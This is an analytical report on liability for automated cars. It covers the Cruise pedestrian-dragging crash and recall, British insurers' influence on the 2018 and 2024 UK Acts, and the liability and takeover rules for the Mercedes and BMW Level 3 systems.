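After a collision, Cruise's software estimated what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it was. It then chose between staying put and pulling over. Pulling over was meant to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic, which is sensible after another car scrapes the side. On October 2 the software got two of the three relevant facts wrong:

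| | Software's answer | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| What did the car hit? | Not a vehicle, so treat it as a person | A person |
| Where was the impact? | On the side | At the front |
| Is the car already in the outermost lane? | No | Yes |
| Resulting manoeuvre | Pull over | Emergency stop |

The car dragged the pedestrian because its software misjudged where she was. To locate an impact, the software looked up where it had been tracking the object just before contact. She was so low and close that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It had also lost track of her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect the choice of manoeuvre, because the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person.

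The other mistake came from a mislabelled lane edge in the car's map, which made the car look for a lane it was already in. If the label had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was, and no one would have noticed the weakness in the collision rule that night.

Exponent found no failed part and no software fault in the narrow sense. The map label aside, the system did what Cruise had designed it to do, which in product liability terms points to a design defect. The rule depended on locating a person when the sensors were least able to do so, and the car did not default to caution when the person's location was unknown. Moving the car wrongly can kill someone trapped underneath, while keeping it still needlessly blocks a lane until someone moves it, although another vehicle may also run into it. If moving wrongly is 10,000 times as bad as staying put needlessly (an invented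 ratio), the car should move only when the chance that someone is trapped is below about one in 10,000.

A Level 4 car should usually do better than stop in its lane, but after hitting a person, it should stay stopped until somebody has checked that it can move safely. Koopman suspects that Cruise favoured pulling over because San Francisco had complained loudly about stalled robotaxis blocking its streets. That is a guess, and the timing weakens it, because the recalled software dates from October 2021, almost two years before the traffic jam he cites. Even so, public pressure can make a design less safe.

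Koopman argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the car should wait for remote staff before it moves, which would have avoided the drag entirely. The delay could have been short, because Cruise's contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. But remote staff can also misjudge a scene. One of them saw the woman land on the hood, yet Cruise's remote centre initially classed the crash as a "minor collision".

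### What the recall fixed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on November 2, covered all 950 units of its driverless software. The old version could pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. According to the filing, a car with the new version "would have remained stationary" after the October 2 collision.

The filing names the collision detection subsystem as the part that changed but doesn't explain how the update produces that result. Cruise may have improved how the software locates an impact, or it may have programmed the car to stay stopped whenever the location was uncertain. The first repair would still depend on the software locating the impact correctly, while the second would also protect people in crashes that nobody had simulated.

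Cruise estimated, from past driving data and simulations, that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At those rates, the chance of seeing at least one such collision in that distance was between about 5% and 40%, so Cruise could easily have expanded its fleet for years before discovering the fault on the road.

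The recall did not address the car's speeding up toward a pedestrian or its failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision. NHTSA had opened a broader investigation on October 16 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports filed under the federal order and public videos and posts. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which had ended in a collision. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise no longer had any automated cars on public roads, so it never ruled on whether the cars had been cautious enough.

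Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, later had a milder version of the same problem. In May 2025 a person on an electric scooter ran into an empty Zoox car in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car then moved off, without touching the rider again. In response, Zoox recalled its software to make its cars better at staying still when someone might be close by. Zoox still needed this change 19 months after Cruise's crash, which suggests that the lesson had not spread very far.

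### What Cruise left out

A Cruise engineer described the drag in an internal message at 3:45 a.m., about six hours after the crash. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed regulators later that morning, and it appears in notes from one preparatory meeting as the "biggest issue". Yet in their meetings with NHTSA and the California DMV, Cruise's staff tried to play a 45-second video and waited for questions. A poor internet connection probably froze or blanked out the part showing the drag, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. San Francisco officials saw the same video without interruptions that afternoon and immediately asked why the car had moved again.

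The written reports were harder to excuse, because a bad connection could not have affected them. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) records that Cruise's one-day and ten-day crash reports both omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian, although NHTSA asks for "post-crash details" on the form. A paralegal had drafted the reports with little supervision.

Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone had intended to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news stories that had left out the Nissan. The best evidence against intentional deception is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash. But Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that its report omits GM's internal discussions.

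In November 2024 Cruise admitted to more than its lawyers had found. It accepted responsibility for a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years in return for a fine, cooperation and a compliance programme.

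By then Cruise had long since lost its permits. The California DMV suspended them on October 24, 2023, because the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether the fleet could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and because Cruise had not disclosed the pullover. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and the timing supports that, since it came eight days after a meeting at which DMV officials accused Cruise of misleading them. But the safety concern would have applied even if Cruise had been open.

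### The bill

The settlement with the injured woman was far larger than the fines. Fortune (2024) put it at $8 million to $12 million, citing an unnamed source.

| Consequence | Cost to Cruise |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the victim, early 2024 | $8 million to $12 million |
| CPUC penalty, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA penalty, September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Federal criminal fine, November 2024 | $500,000 |

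Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000. A CPUC ruling shows that a judge there asked why Cruise should not pay the daily maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full story. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise eventually paid that amount. The three public penalties total about $2.1 million, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the settlement.

The victim had a strong claim against Cruise even though another driver had hit her first. California law can require a company that is partly at fault to pay all of a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, except any share due to the victim's own carelessness. This rule matters most when the other wrongdoer has fled. Dragging the victim was also a separate harm that Cruise could not blame on the Nissan's driver.

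All these sums were small compared with the cost of running the company. Cruise lost more than $700 million in the third quarter of 2023, which ended two days before the crash, according to Insurance Journal. That is about $7.6 million a day, so the settlement equaled between one and two days' losses.

### The repair and the closure

Tort law probably had little to do with the repair, since the crash itself was reason enough to look for the fault. Cruise began investigating immediately after the crash, finished its review on October 23 and had installed the update in its supervised test cars by November 2. The settlement came the following year (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise must have expected a claim from the first night, but its recall filing does not mention one.

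Regulators had a clearer influence on what Cruise did with its fleet. The filing lists the California DMV's decision among the reasons Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere on October 26. The DMV also required Cruise to explain the cause of the crash and show that it had tested its changes before it could get its permits back. Cruise therefore could not have resumed driverless operations in California without fixing the software.

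Cruise's robotaxi programme lasted another year. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives, cancelled its expansion and laid off 24% of its staff. In autumn 2024, Cruise was restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. That December, General Motors stopped funding the programme, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year, about 100 times the lowest estimate of what Cruise had paid the victim and the government combined.

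General Motors ended the business because it came to see the cost as too high, and losing the permits probably contributed to that change of view. In June 2023 the company was still forecasting that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, which made losses of $700 million a quarter look like an investment. After the suspension, Cruise lost more than a year of driverless operation while its main rival, Waymo, kept carrying passengers.

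## British insurers' conditions for calling a car automated

In the American cases, most of the pressure on a design came after a crash, but British insurers began setting out what they wanted from automated cars in 2016, years before anyone in Britain could legally use one. They did this through their trade body, the Association of British Insurers (ABI), and Thatcham Research, the vehicle-testing centre they fund.

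### The insurer pays first

In *Driverless Cars*, their joint reply to a government consultation, Thatcham Research and the Association of British Insurers opposed making drivers buy a separate product liability policy for the times when the car drives. They thought this too complicated and feared that it would leave some victims without enough cover. They proposed a single motor policy, with a legal right for the insurer to recover its costs from the maker. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* follows that plan.

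The Act covers cars that the transport secretary has listed as able to drive themselves safely. It applies while such a car is in a mode in which nobody controls it or needs to monitor it. If a listed car hits a cyclist while driving itself, the cyclist can claim from the car's insurer without proving a defect. The person in the driver's seat can also claim for their own injuries, which ordinary compulsory insurance does not cover. Apart from two exclusions for altered or outdated software, the insurer can refuse that person's claim only if the crash was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

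Once a judgment, an arbitration or an enforceable agreement has fixed the amount, the insurer can pursue anyone else who was liable to the cyclist. It has two years to do so, according to *Driverless Vehicles and Product Liability*, a guide by the law firm Keoghs. The insurer has only the rights the cyclist had against the maker, so it still has to prove negligence, or a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed long before cars received software over the air. *The road ahead*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, calls the insurer's position "unenviable" because it pays the whole claim and may then face a long legal battle with the maker.

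### Missed updates and altered software

The 2018 Act lets an insurer limit its cover if a crash results directly from a software change that the policy prohibits and that the insured person made or knew about. The insurer can also limit its cover if the crash results directly from the insured person's failure to install an update that they knew, or ought reasonably to have known, was safety-critical. These limits apply only to insured people's own claims. The insurer must still compensate an injured cyclist, for example, but can then try to recover the money from the insured person who was at fault, as far as the policy allows.

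Whether an insurer can use the second exclusion depends on how the maker designs its updates. An update is safety-critical if it would be unsafe to use the car without it. Mills & Reeve's *Self-driving cars and safety-critical software updates* criticised this definition as circular while the law was still a bill. An owner told only that a new version is available can plausibly deny knowing that the update was safety-critical. For an insurer to rebut this, the maker would have to label safety-critical updates plainly and record when the owner saw the notice and when the car installed the update. In 2017 Thatcham also asked for every car's software status to be available by its identification number, so that insurers could see which cars were running old versions.

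A safer design would keep the automation off until the car had installed the update. The Act does not require this, but it gives the maker a reason to do it. If the maker knows an update is safety-critical and still lets the car drive itself without it, an insurer trying to recover its payout from the maker has a good argument that the car was defective.

### What counted as automated

In August 2017 a group of insurers led by the ABI asked for a clear distinction between "assisted" and "automated" driving, as Stone (2017) reported in *UK insurers want a clear distinction between 'assisted' and 'automated' driving systems*. Thatcham's *Insurers set out criteria for what drivers should expect from vehicles* then listed ten criteria. Besides meeting the demands in the table below, a car had to obey traffic law, handle every situation its maker could reasonably expect, and have back-up systems.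 In 2019 Thatcham and the ABI expanded the list to 12 principles, which Thatcham's *'Guardian Angel' role for Automated Driving systems vital to safe implementation* summarises. The additions included in-car training and driver monitoring.

The definition affected insurers' costs as well as safety. If the government listed a system as automated when it still needed a watchful driver, insurers would have to pay for crashes that happened while the driver wasn't watching, including for the driver's own injuries.

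Most of the later rules in the table come from the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on how to carry out the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The UN rule is Regulation 157, which covers systems that drive a car within its lane.

| Insurers' demand | What regulators adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Operating limits:** confine automation to certain roads, at first motorways | Motorways only for lane-keeping systems in 2021; the 2024 Act judges each feature by location and circumstances | Adopted |
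| **Takeover time:** adequate notice, which insurers put at over 15 seconds in 2020 | At least 10 seconds in the UN rule; "long enough", without a number, in the 2024 Act | Principle adopted, figure not |
| **Handover:** a clear offer that the driver confirms | A signal that the person can perceive, and another when time runs out | Partly adopted |
| **Safe stop:** never in a live lane | Lane-keeping systems could stop in their lane; the 2024 Act requires the car to deal "safely" with a driver who does not respond | Failed in 2021, unsettled since |
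| **Emergencies:** the car avoids a crash without the driver's help | Emergency manoeuvres in the UN rule | Adopted, though insurers doubted the systems' ability |
| **Other activities:** email and films only on the car's own screen | Built-in screens allowed if they switch off for a takeover; phones still banned | Adopted |
| **Naming:** the name makes the car's ability clear | The 2024 Act reserves certain terms for authorised cars, with the list left to later rules | Adopted in principle |
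| **Crash data:** record and report which systems were on | A recorder in the UN rule; insurers' access undecided | Half adopted |

The insurers did not necessarily cause a later rule just because it matches one of their demands. The ABI's *Automated Vehicles* (2024) claims that Regulation 157 reflects much of the insurers' technical advice, but the ABI is a lobby group describing its own success. Carmakers and governments negotiated the regulation, and any sensible regulator would have wanted some of these features anyway.

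### The dispute over lane-keeping

The insurers lost the argument about which systems should count as automated. In 2020 the government was considering whether to let drivers look away while an Automated Lane Keeping System drove on motorways at up to 70 mph. In *Government urged to revise Automated Lane Keeping System plans* (2020), Thatcham and the ABI objected that these systems met only two of the 12 principles. A system might miss debris in the road, or might not slow or move over for somebody climbing out of a broken-down car. If it recognised the red X that closes a motorway lane, it could only stop under the sign, because it was not allowed to change lanes.

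Thatcham also argued that the sensors could interpret the road only about 120 metres ahead, or four seconds at motorway speed, while studies suggested that a driver needs more than 15 seconds to take over properly. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the system is supposed to keep driving and braking while the driver gets ready. Braking at 7 m/s², a car doing 70 mph stops in about 70 metres, well inside the sensors' range. The insurers' examples were more convincing. Sensor range does not help if the software fails to recognise debris, and a car stopped in a live lane is a new hazard.

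Others shared the concern. The Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2021) summarised 186 responses. 41% of respondents were worried about automatically treating every approved lane-keeping system as automated, while 33% were not. Most of those who explained their worry thought the systems were really driver assistance, and some quoted the insurers' paper.

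Ministers nevertheless classed the systems as automated in April 2021. Thatcham's research director, Matthew Avery, replied that they "are not automated" (Motor1, *UK government claims self-driving cars are coming in 2021*). The department's announcement, *Government paves the way for self-driving vehicles on UK roads* (2021), limited them to 37 mph, a speed from which the same car could stop in about 20 metres. The limit met part of the insurers' objection, but the UN rule already set it, so it is weak evidence that the insurers changed the government's mind. The department hoped to see the first such cars that year, but none was on the list by the end of the year.

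### Who was driving?

Insurers asked for crash data before they set criteria for automation. In February 2016, Thatcham and the ABI asked for a record from 30 seconds before a crash to 15 seconds after it. The record would show the time and place, whether the car was in automated mode, when that mode began, when the driver last interacted with the system, and any braking or steering by the driver. The ABI later told the government that the new payment system would not work without collision data, according to slides by its adviser Ben Howarth.

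The 2018 Act makes this record essential because the insurer must compensate an injured person in the driver's seat if the car was driving itself. If that person was driving, compulsory insurance does not cover their own injuries. They therefore have a reason to blame the automation, and the maker, which holds the data, has a reason to blame them.

By 2024 the ABI wanted same-day or next-day access to the data through an online portal, in a format that insurers could read without hiring an expert. It wanted makers to keep the data for three years and four months, to cover the three-year deadline for injury claims. It also wanted records of near-misses, and considered air-bag deployment too high a threshold for saving data. NHTSA noted in its Autopilot investigation that most crashes reported to police do not set off air bags, which supports the ABI on that point. But the ABI was wrong to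 cite NHTSA's crash reporting order as a precedent for the 45 seconds of data it wanted, because the order's look-back window does not govern how much data a car stores. California's storage rule for test cars would have been a better example.

The clearest evidence of the insurers' influence is that the Department for Transport credits them with helping to get location data into the Law Commissions' recommendations. The commissions, the official law-reform bodies whose review led to the 2024 Act, proposed recording the time and location whenever the automation switches on or off or the car detects a collision. The UN's draft rules for automated driving also required a location for each such entry.

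Insurers have had less success in getting the data. The Law Commissions recommended a duty to disclose it to insurers, but the 2024 Act only allows the government to create one. The government accepted the recommendation but was still considering how to act on it when it issued its call for evidence, along with a proposal to make companies keep the data for 39 months. Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* describes disclosure as a "pivotal unresolved issue". Without a duty, insurers would have to rely on agreements with makers and on the consent of customers, who can't give it if they have been killed or badly injured.

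### The company behind the wheel

The 2018 Act settles who pays the victim, and the 2024 Act makes a company answerable to the state for how the car drives. Every authorised car must have such a company, called an authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for keeping the car within the safety rules throughout its working life. To be authorised, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring the road. If nobody in the car needs to be ready to drive, a licensed operator must oversee the trip.

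If the car does need someone ready to take over, the Act calls that person the user-in-charge and gives them immunity from offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding. The immunity continues after a handover if careful and competent driving could not have avoided the offence. The user-in-charge would therefore not usually be criminally liable if an authorised car's system gave up control less than two seconds before a crash, as Autopilot did in *Benavides*.

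The user-in-charge normally loses the immunity if they ignore a proper takeover request until the time runs out, but the car must still respond safely if they do. They also lose it if they tamper with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised conditions. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or illegal parking. The draft UN rules, like the Act, set no minimum takeover time, so a maker would have to justify the time it chose in its safety case.

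The safety standard requires an automated car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This is stricter than matching the average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, but it is hard to measure. When the government used a similar test for lane-keeping systems in 2021, respondents complained that it was vague. The 2024 Act leaves the detail to a Statement of Safety Principles, on which the government stopped taking evidence in September 2025.

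Under the 2024 Act, regulators will be able to fine the responsible company or suspend its authorisation, and prosecutors can charge it if it misleads regulators about safety. None of this requires an insurer to sue, so the Act could put pressure on engineers even if the recovery right in the 2018 Act turns out to be weak.

### Permits without driverless taxis

Most of the 2024 Act still needed secondary rules in 2026. In *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme* (2026), Jones Day expected the Act to come fully into force from late 2027. The government brought the part on passenger services into force early, on May 15, 2026, but without its civil penalties for breaking permit rules, according to Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks technology law.

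On September 3, Uber and Wayve, a British developer, began carrying paying passengers in London with a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the companies used ordinary private-hire licences, under which the driver must be ready to intervene and stays legally responsible. At the time, no company had completed even the first stage of getting a driverless permit in London. Because someone has to supervise these cars, they are not "driving themselves" under the 2018 Act, so a crash would probably lead to an ordinary motor claim.

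A London permit also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted in October that the authority had promised guidance on how it would decide but given no date. The Assembly's transport committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's roads.

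### Can insurers change a design?

With so little automated driving on British roads, the insurers' right to recover from makers has had almost no chance to influence a design. As automated driving spreads, that influence will depend partly on the size of the claims. Suppose proving a software defect costs £200,000 in legal and expert fees. An insurer might spend that to recover £5 million for a brain injury, but not £10,000 for a dented car and a sore neck. If one fault caused 100 such minor crashes, the claims would total £1 million, but an insurer with a tenth of the market would hold only £100,000 of them, too little to justify the expense. Insurers could solve this by pooling their claims, and cheap access to crash data would lower the cost of proof.

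Insurers may also lack the expertise. Only 10% of the senior British insurance executives surveyed for KPMG's *The autonomous vehicle insurer* (2016) had a strategic plan for driverless cars, though insurers' detailed data demands in 2024 suggest that the industry has learned a good deal since then. Insurers also have mixed motives. The ABI argued that recovering costs from manufacturers would hold down motor premiums, but some insurance groups also sell liability cover to manufacturers. In the *Benavides* appeal, an American insurers' association supported Tesla.

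Insurers can also influence carmakers through premiums, without having to prove a defect. Thatcham runs the ABI's Group Rating system, which gives insurers advisory ratings of the relative risk of different car models. Cars with automatic emergency braking as standard have received better ratings, so their makers can advertise cheaper insurance. But automatic emergency braking is a driver-assistance feature with a long claims record, and automated cars in Britain have no such record for insurers to use in setting premiums.

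The American insurer Lemonade has gone further. In January 2026 it announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual rate for each mile driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on, starting in Arizona. The discount depends on data from the car that separates automated miles from manual ones, so it gives carmakers a commercial reason to share such data. The system was already on sale, so the discount cannot have influenced its original design. It also encourages owners to use a Level 2 system more, but does not in itself require Tesla to monitor them better.

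Insurers have mostly asked governments to set design requirements rather than set their own. NAMIC (2020), an American association of mutual insurers, told Congress that government standards and independent checks of design and testing should supplement car makers' own certification. An insurer could instead refuse to cover a test fleet unless the developer kept a safety driver or avoided certain roads. British insurers have covered many trials, but they rarely publish the terms.

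## Mercedes, BMW and the Cybercab: selling a car that drives itself

At Level 2 a carmaker can blame the driver for a crash, as Tesla did in *Benavides* with partial success. At Level 3 the driver may look away while the system is on, so the maker can no longer argue that an attentive driver would have braked. It can still blame a driver who ignored a takeover request, but liability for most other crashes will depend on what the software did. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. Both dropped Level 3 in 2026 and went back to Level 2.

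### What Mercedes promised

In March 2022, Road & Track reported that Mercedes would accept "full legal responsibility" for a car whenever its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, was active. Nelson and Niehaus (2022), two lawyers who quoted the report, called the commitment "practically illusory" in its effect on American consumers and insurers.

Mercedes's commitment was narrower than the magazine suggested. According to Thatcham Research, Mercedes would take responsibility for collisions "directly caused by a fault with its technology", but not when the driver had "failed to comply with their duty of care". *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System* (Hope, 2022) gives the example of a driver who does not take control when the car asks. Hope also describes Mercedes as the first carmaker to make such a commitment, although Volvo's chief executive made a similar pledge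 in 2015, before Volvo had such a car to sell.

Suppose a car in Drive Pilot hits a dark piece of debris that no sensor on the market could have detected. If Mercedes had accepted full responsibility, it would pay. Under the narrower commitment, it could reply that its technology was not at fault, and someone would have to prove otherwise. Product liability law already makes a carmaker pay for proven defects, so the promise added little for victims. In its own explanation of liability, updated in May 2024, Mercedes-Benz makes no broader offer and describes the maker's responsibility for defects as the same for automated and conventional cars.

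A plaintiff in an American court could still have cited the publicity against Mercedes under the consumer-expectations test, as evidence that ordinary buyers expected the car to drive without their help.

Mercedes also could not promise anyone immunity from prosecution. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law Commentary* (2023) points out that an American court could hold the person in the driver's seat criminally responsible if the automation failed, whatever the owner's manual says. Arizona had already prosecuted Uber's test operator. This risk makes the feature harder to sell, because its appeal is that the buyer can stop paying attention.

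### Keeper, driver and maker in German law

Under German law, a car's keeper, driver and maker can all be liable for a crash. A 2026 paper by the research service of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, explains how this applies to automated cars. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper liable regardless of fault, and section 18 makes the driver liable too unless they can show that they were not careless. Automation relieves none of the three of liability, and it raises the cap on the keeper's no-fault liability for deaths and injuries in one crash from €5 million to €10 million.

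Under the Act, as reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, a person who switches on a Level 3 system is still legally the driver while the car steers itself. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals them to, or when obvious circumstances, such as thick fog, show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. The Act does not set a time limit in seconds. The German government explained in a Bundestag document that "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which depends on the facts of each case.

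Bundestag records show that in 2017 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, objected to the draft of these rules because it put so much of the remaining risk on the driver. Parliament then added the express right to look away but kept the duty to notice obvious problems.

Suppose a car in Drive Pilot hits a stationary van while its driver is watching a film, and the car never issued a takeover request. The van's owner claims from the keeper's insurer, which pays whether or not the software was faulty. The driver can argue that the law allowed him to look away. Mercedes pays only if somebody then proves a defect, and Pütz and colleagues doubted that insurers would often try.

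### A takeover, step by step

Both German systems needed approval under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which allows lane-keeping automation only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier or gap between the two directions of traffic. It also sets out in detail how the car hands control back to the driver.

The car must have detected at least two signs in the past 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it has not, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds without a response it issues a takeover request. It also issues one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

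For a predictable limit, such as the car's motorway exit, the car has to issue a takeover request early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. For something unforeseen, such as roadworks or a missing lane marking, it issues the request as soon as it detects the problem. The car gives a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and cuts off any film playing on its own screen.

The table shows what happens if the driver never responds, assuming the car holds its speed until it begins braking to a stop. The regulation allows the car to slow down sooner.

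| Stage | Time after the request | Distance covered at 60 km/h | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest point for the warning to intensify | 4 seconds | 67 m | 144 m |
| Earliest start of the stopping manoeuvre | 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Car at a standstill, after braking at 4 m/s² | 14 seconds at 60 km/h, 19 at 130 km/h | 201 m | 524 m |

The car keeps driving during those ten seconds, braking or swerving in an emergency if it has to, unless a serious failure of the car or the automation occurs, in which case it may begin to stop at once. The regulation requires the sensors to see at least 46 metres ahead for a top speed of 60 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. At those speeds, the car would reach an obstacle at the edge of the required range in about three or four seconds. It therefore has to deal with sudden hazards alone, with the person in the driver's seat as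 a backup for conditions that change slowly.

The regulation also guards against the accidental steering overrides that NHTSA found in its Autopilot investigation. A driver generally has to be holding the wheel to switch the system off. Once it is off, the car may not automatically switch to a lower level of automation that continues to steer or control speed.

The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records that in June 2022 the UN forum adopted an amendment raising the limit to 130 km/h, which took effect in January 2023. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. This partly addresses the British insurers' complaint about cars stopping in live lanes, though a car may still stop in its lane if it has no better option.

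### The record of who was driving

Every car approved under the regulation needs a recorder, and the automation may not switch on unless the recorder is working. The recorder logs each time the system starts, stops or asks the driver to take over, along with the reason. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, stopping manoeuvres, serious failures and collisions that the car detects. Each entry carries the date and a time accurate to within a second, and the recorder must preserve the order of entries that share a timestamp. The data has to survive a severe crash and a loss of power.

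In the van example, the log might show the system switching on at 17:42:10, an emergency manoeuvre at 17:58:31 and a collision a second later. If the system made no takeover request in between, the driver has a good defence. A request at 17:58:15 would make his defence much weaker, because he would have had 17 seconds to respond. But the insurer could then ask why the car had not begun to stop by itself after ten seconds.

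The log does not record what the sensors detected or how the software interpreted it, so it can clear a driver but not prove a defect. To prove one, an insurer or a victim needs the maker's own data. The UN list also leaves out the car's location, which could show whether the car was inside its ODD. Section 63a of the German Act fills that gap by requiring the car to store its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the car, or the car requests a takeover.

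### Where the systems worked

Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot L3 had much narrower ODDs than the Level 2 systems that the same companies sold:

| | Drive Pilot in Germany | Drive Pilot in the United States | Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Roads** | Mapped motorways | Mapped freeways in California and Nevada | Mapped motorways in Germany |
| **Top speed** | 60 km/h, raised to 95 km/h in late 2024 | 40 mph (64 km/h) | 60 km/h |
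| **Light** | Daylight at launch | Daylight | Day or night |
| **Weather** | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| **Traffic** | Moderate to heavy | Heavy | Jams and slow traffic |

Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) also rules out tunnels, toll booths and temporary construction sites. The car checks that it is on an approved stretch of road by using satellite positioning and by comparing the signs, poles and guardrails around it with those on its map. If its microphones and cameras detect an approaching emergency vehicle, it asks the driver to take over. The system will not switch on outside its ODD, whereas Tesla let McGee use Autopilot on a road it was not meant for.

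At 95 km/h, Drive Pilot had to stay in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. A car ahead makes the task easier because the road it has just covered is probably free of debris, and its brake lights give early warning of trouble. The requirement also means the system cannot be used on an empty road.

BMW offered its system only on the 7 Series and charged €6,000 for it. In *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, BMW Group promoted it as the first system of its kind to work in the dark and credited its sensors, including a lidar. In the United States, Mercedes charged $2,500 a year for Drive Pilot. The California DMV had approved it for highways in the state's main urban regions and the Central Valley, and for Interstate 15 toward Nevada, but commuters there could use it only in daytime traffic jams in good weather.

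### What a faster system would cost its maker

A maker's expected liability for one car is the distance the car drives itself, multiplied by the crash rate, the average loss per crash and the maker's share of that loss. In an invented example, each car drives itself for 5,000 km a year and has one injury crash every 5 million km, and the average loss per crash at 60 km/h is €100,000. The expected loss is €100 per car per year.

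Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a crash at 130 km/h has about 4.7 times the energy of one at 60 km/h. If losses rose in proportion, the average loss would be €470,000. The table compares a maker that can put two-thirds of the blame on the driver, as Tesla did in *Benavides*, with one that bears 90% itself.

| Speed | Maker bears 33% | Maker bears 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | €33 a year | €90 a year |
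| 130 km/h | €155 a year | €423 a year |

Changing both the speed and the share multiplies the maker's cost by nearly 13. Over ten years, the Level 3 maker would owe about €900 per car at 60 km/h, a modest part of the option's €6,000 price, and about €4,200 at 130 km/h. If owners used the faster system for the same number of hours, they would also drive more than twice as far, and the maker would owe more than the price of the option.

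The energy ratio probably understates the difference in severity, because braking removes a fixed amount of energy per metre. Suppose both cars detect an obstacle 50 metres ahead and immediately brake at 5 m/s², the rate used in the UN regulation to set detection ranges. The slower car stops with 22 metres to spare, while the faster one hits the obstacle at about 102 km/h. But damages do not rise smoothly with energy, and 90% is a high share for Germany, where the keeper's insurer may never recover its money. The crash rate matters most, but too few of these cars were on the road for anyone to measure it well.

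### Why Mercedes and BMW gave up

In January 2026 it emerged that the facelifted S-Class would not offer Drive Pilot. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reported by late February that BMW would drop Personal Pilot L3 from the facelifted 7 Series due in April. BMW planned to replace it with a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. That system costs €1,450 on BMW's iX3, about a quarter of the price of Personal Pilot L3. Most buyers want a system that works at normal motorway speeds, and this one also suits BMW because the driver remains responsible.

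Neither company publicly blamed liability. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* quotes a Mercedes spokesman as saying that the existing system had little benefit for customers and that a better one would follow in two or three years. Mercedes also told the trade publication WardsAuto that certifying a Level 3 system state by state in the United States was difficult. BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*.

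Analysts at S&P Global accept those reasons but also name liability, alongside development costs and regulation, as a main cause of the shift to Level 2. They argue that makers kept their Level 3 systems within narrow limits because the makers would be liable for crashes. They offer no internal document or testimony to support this. Their statement that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above is also too simple for Germany, where the keeper's insurer usually pays first.

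The evidence for cost and weak demand is better. Fortune (2024) found that only one Drive Pilot car had been sold in California by April 2024, about four months after sales began. WardsAuto explains that a Level 3 car also needs backup steering, braking and power because it can't count on a human to step in at once. Mercedes also ended its contract with its lidar supplier, Luminar, because Luminar had not met the terms. Luminar later went bankrupt. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 before selling any cars with it. S&P Global attributes that decision to cost, the difficulty of validation and limited consumer interest.

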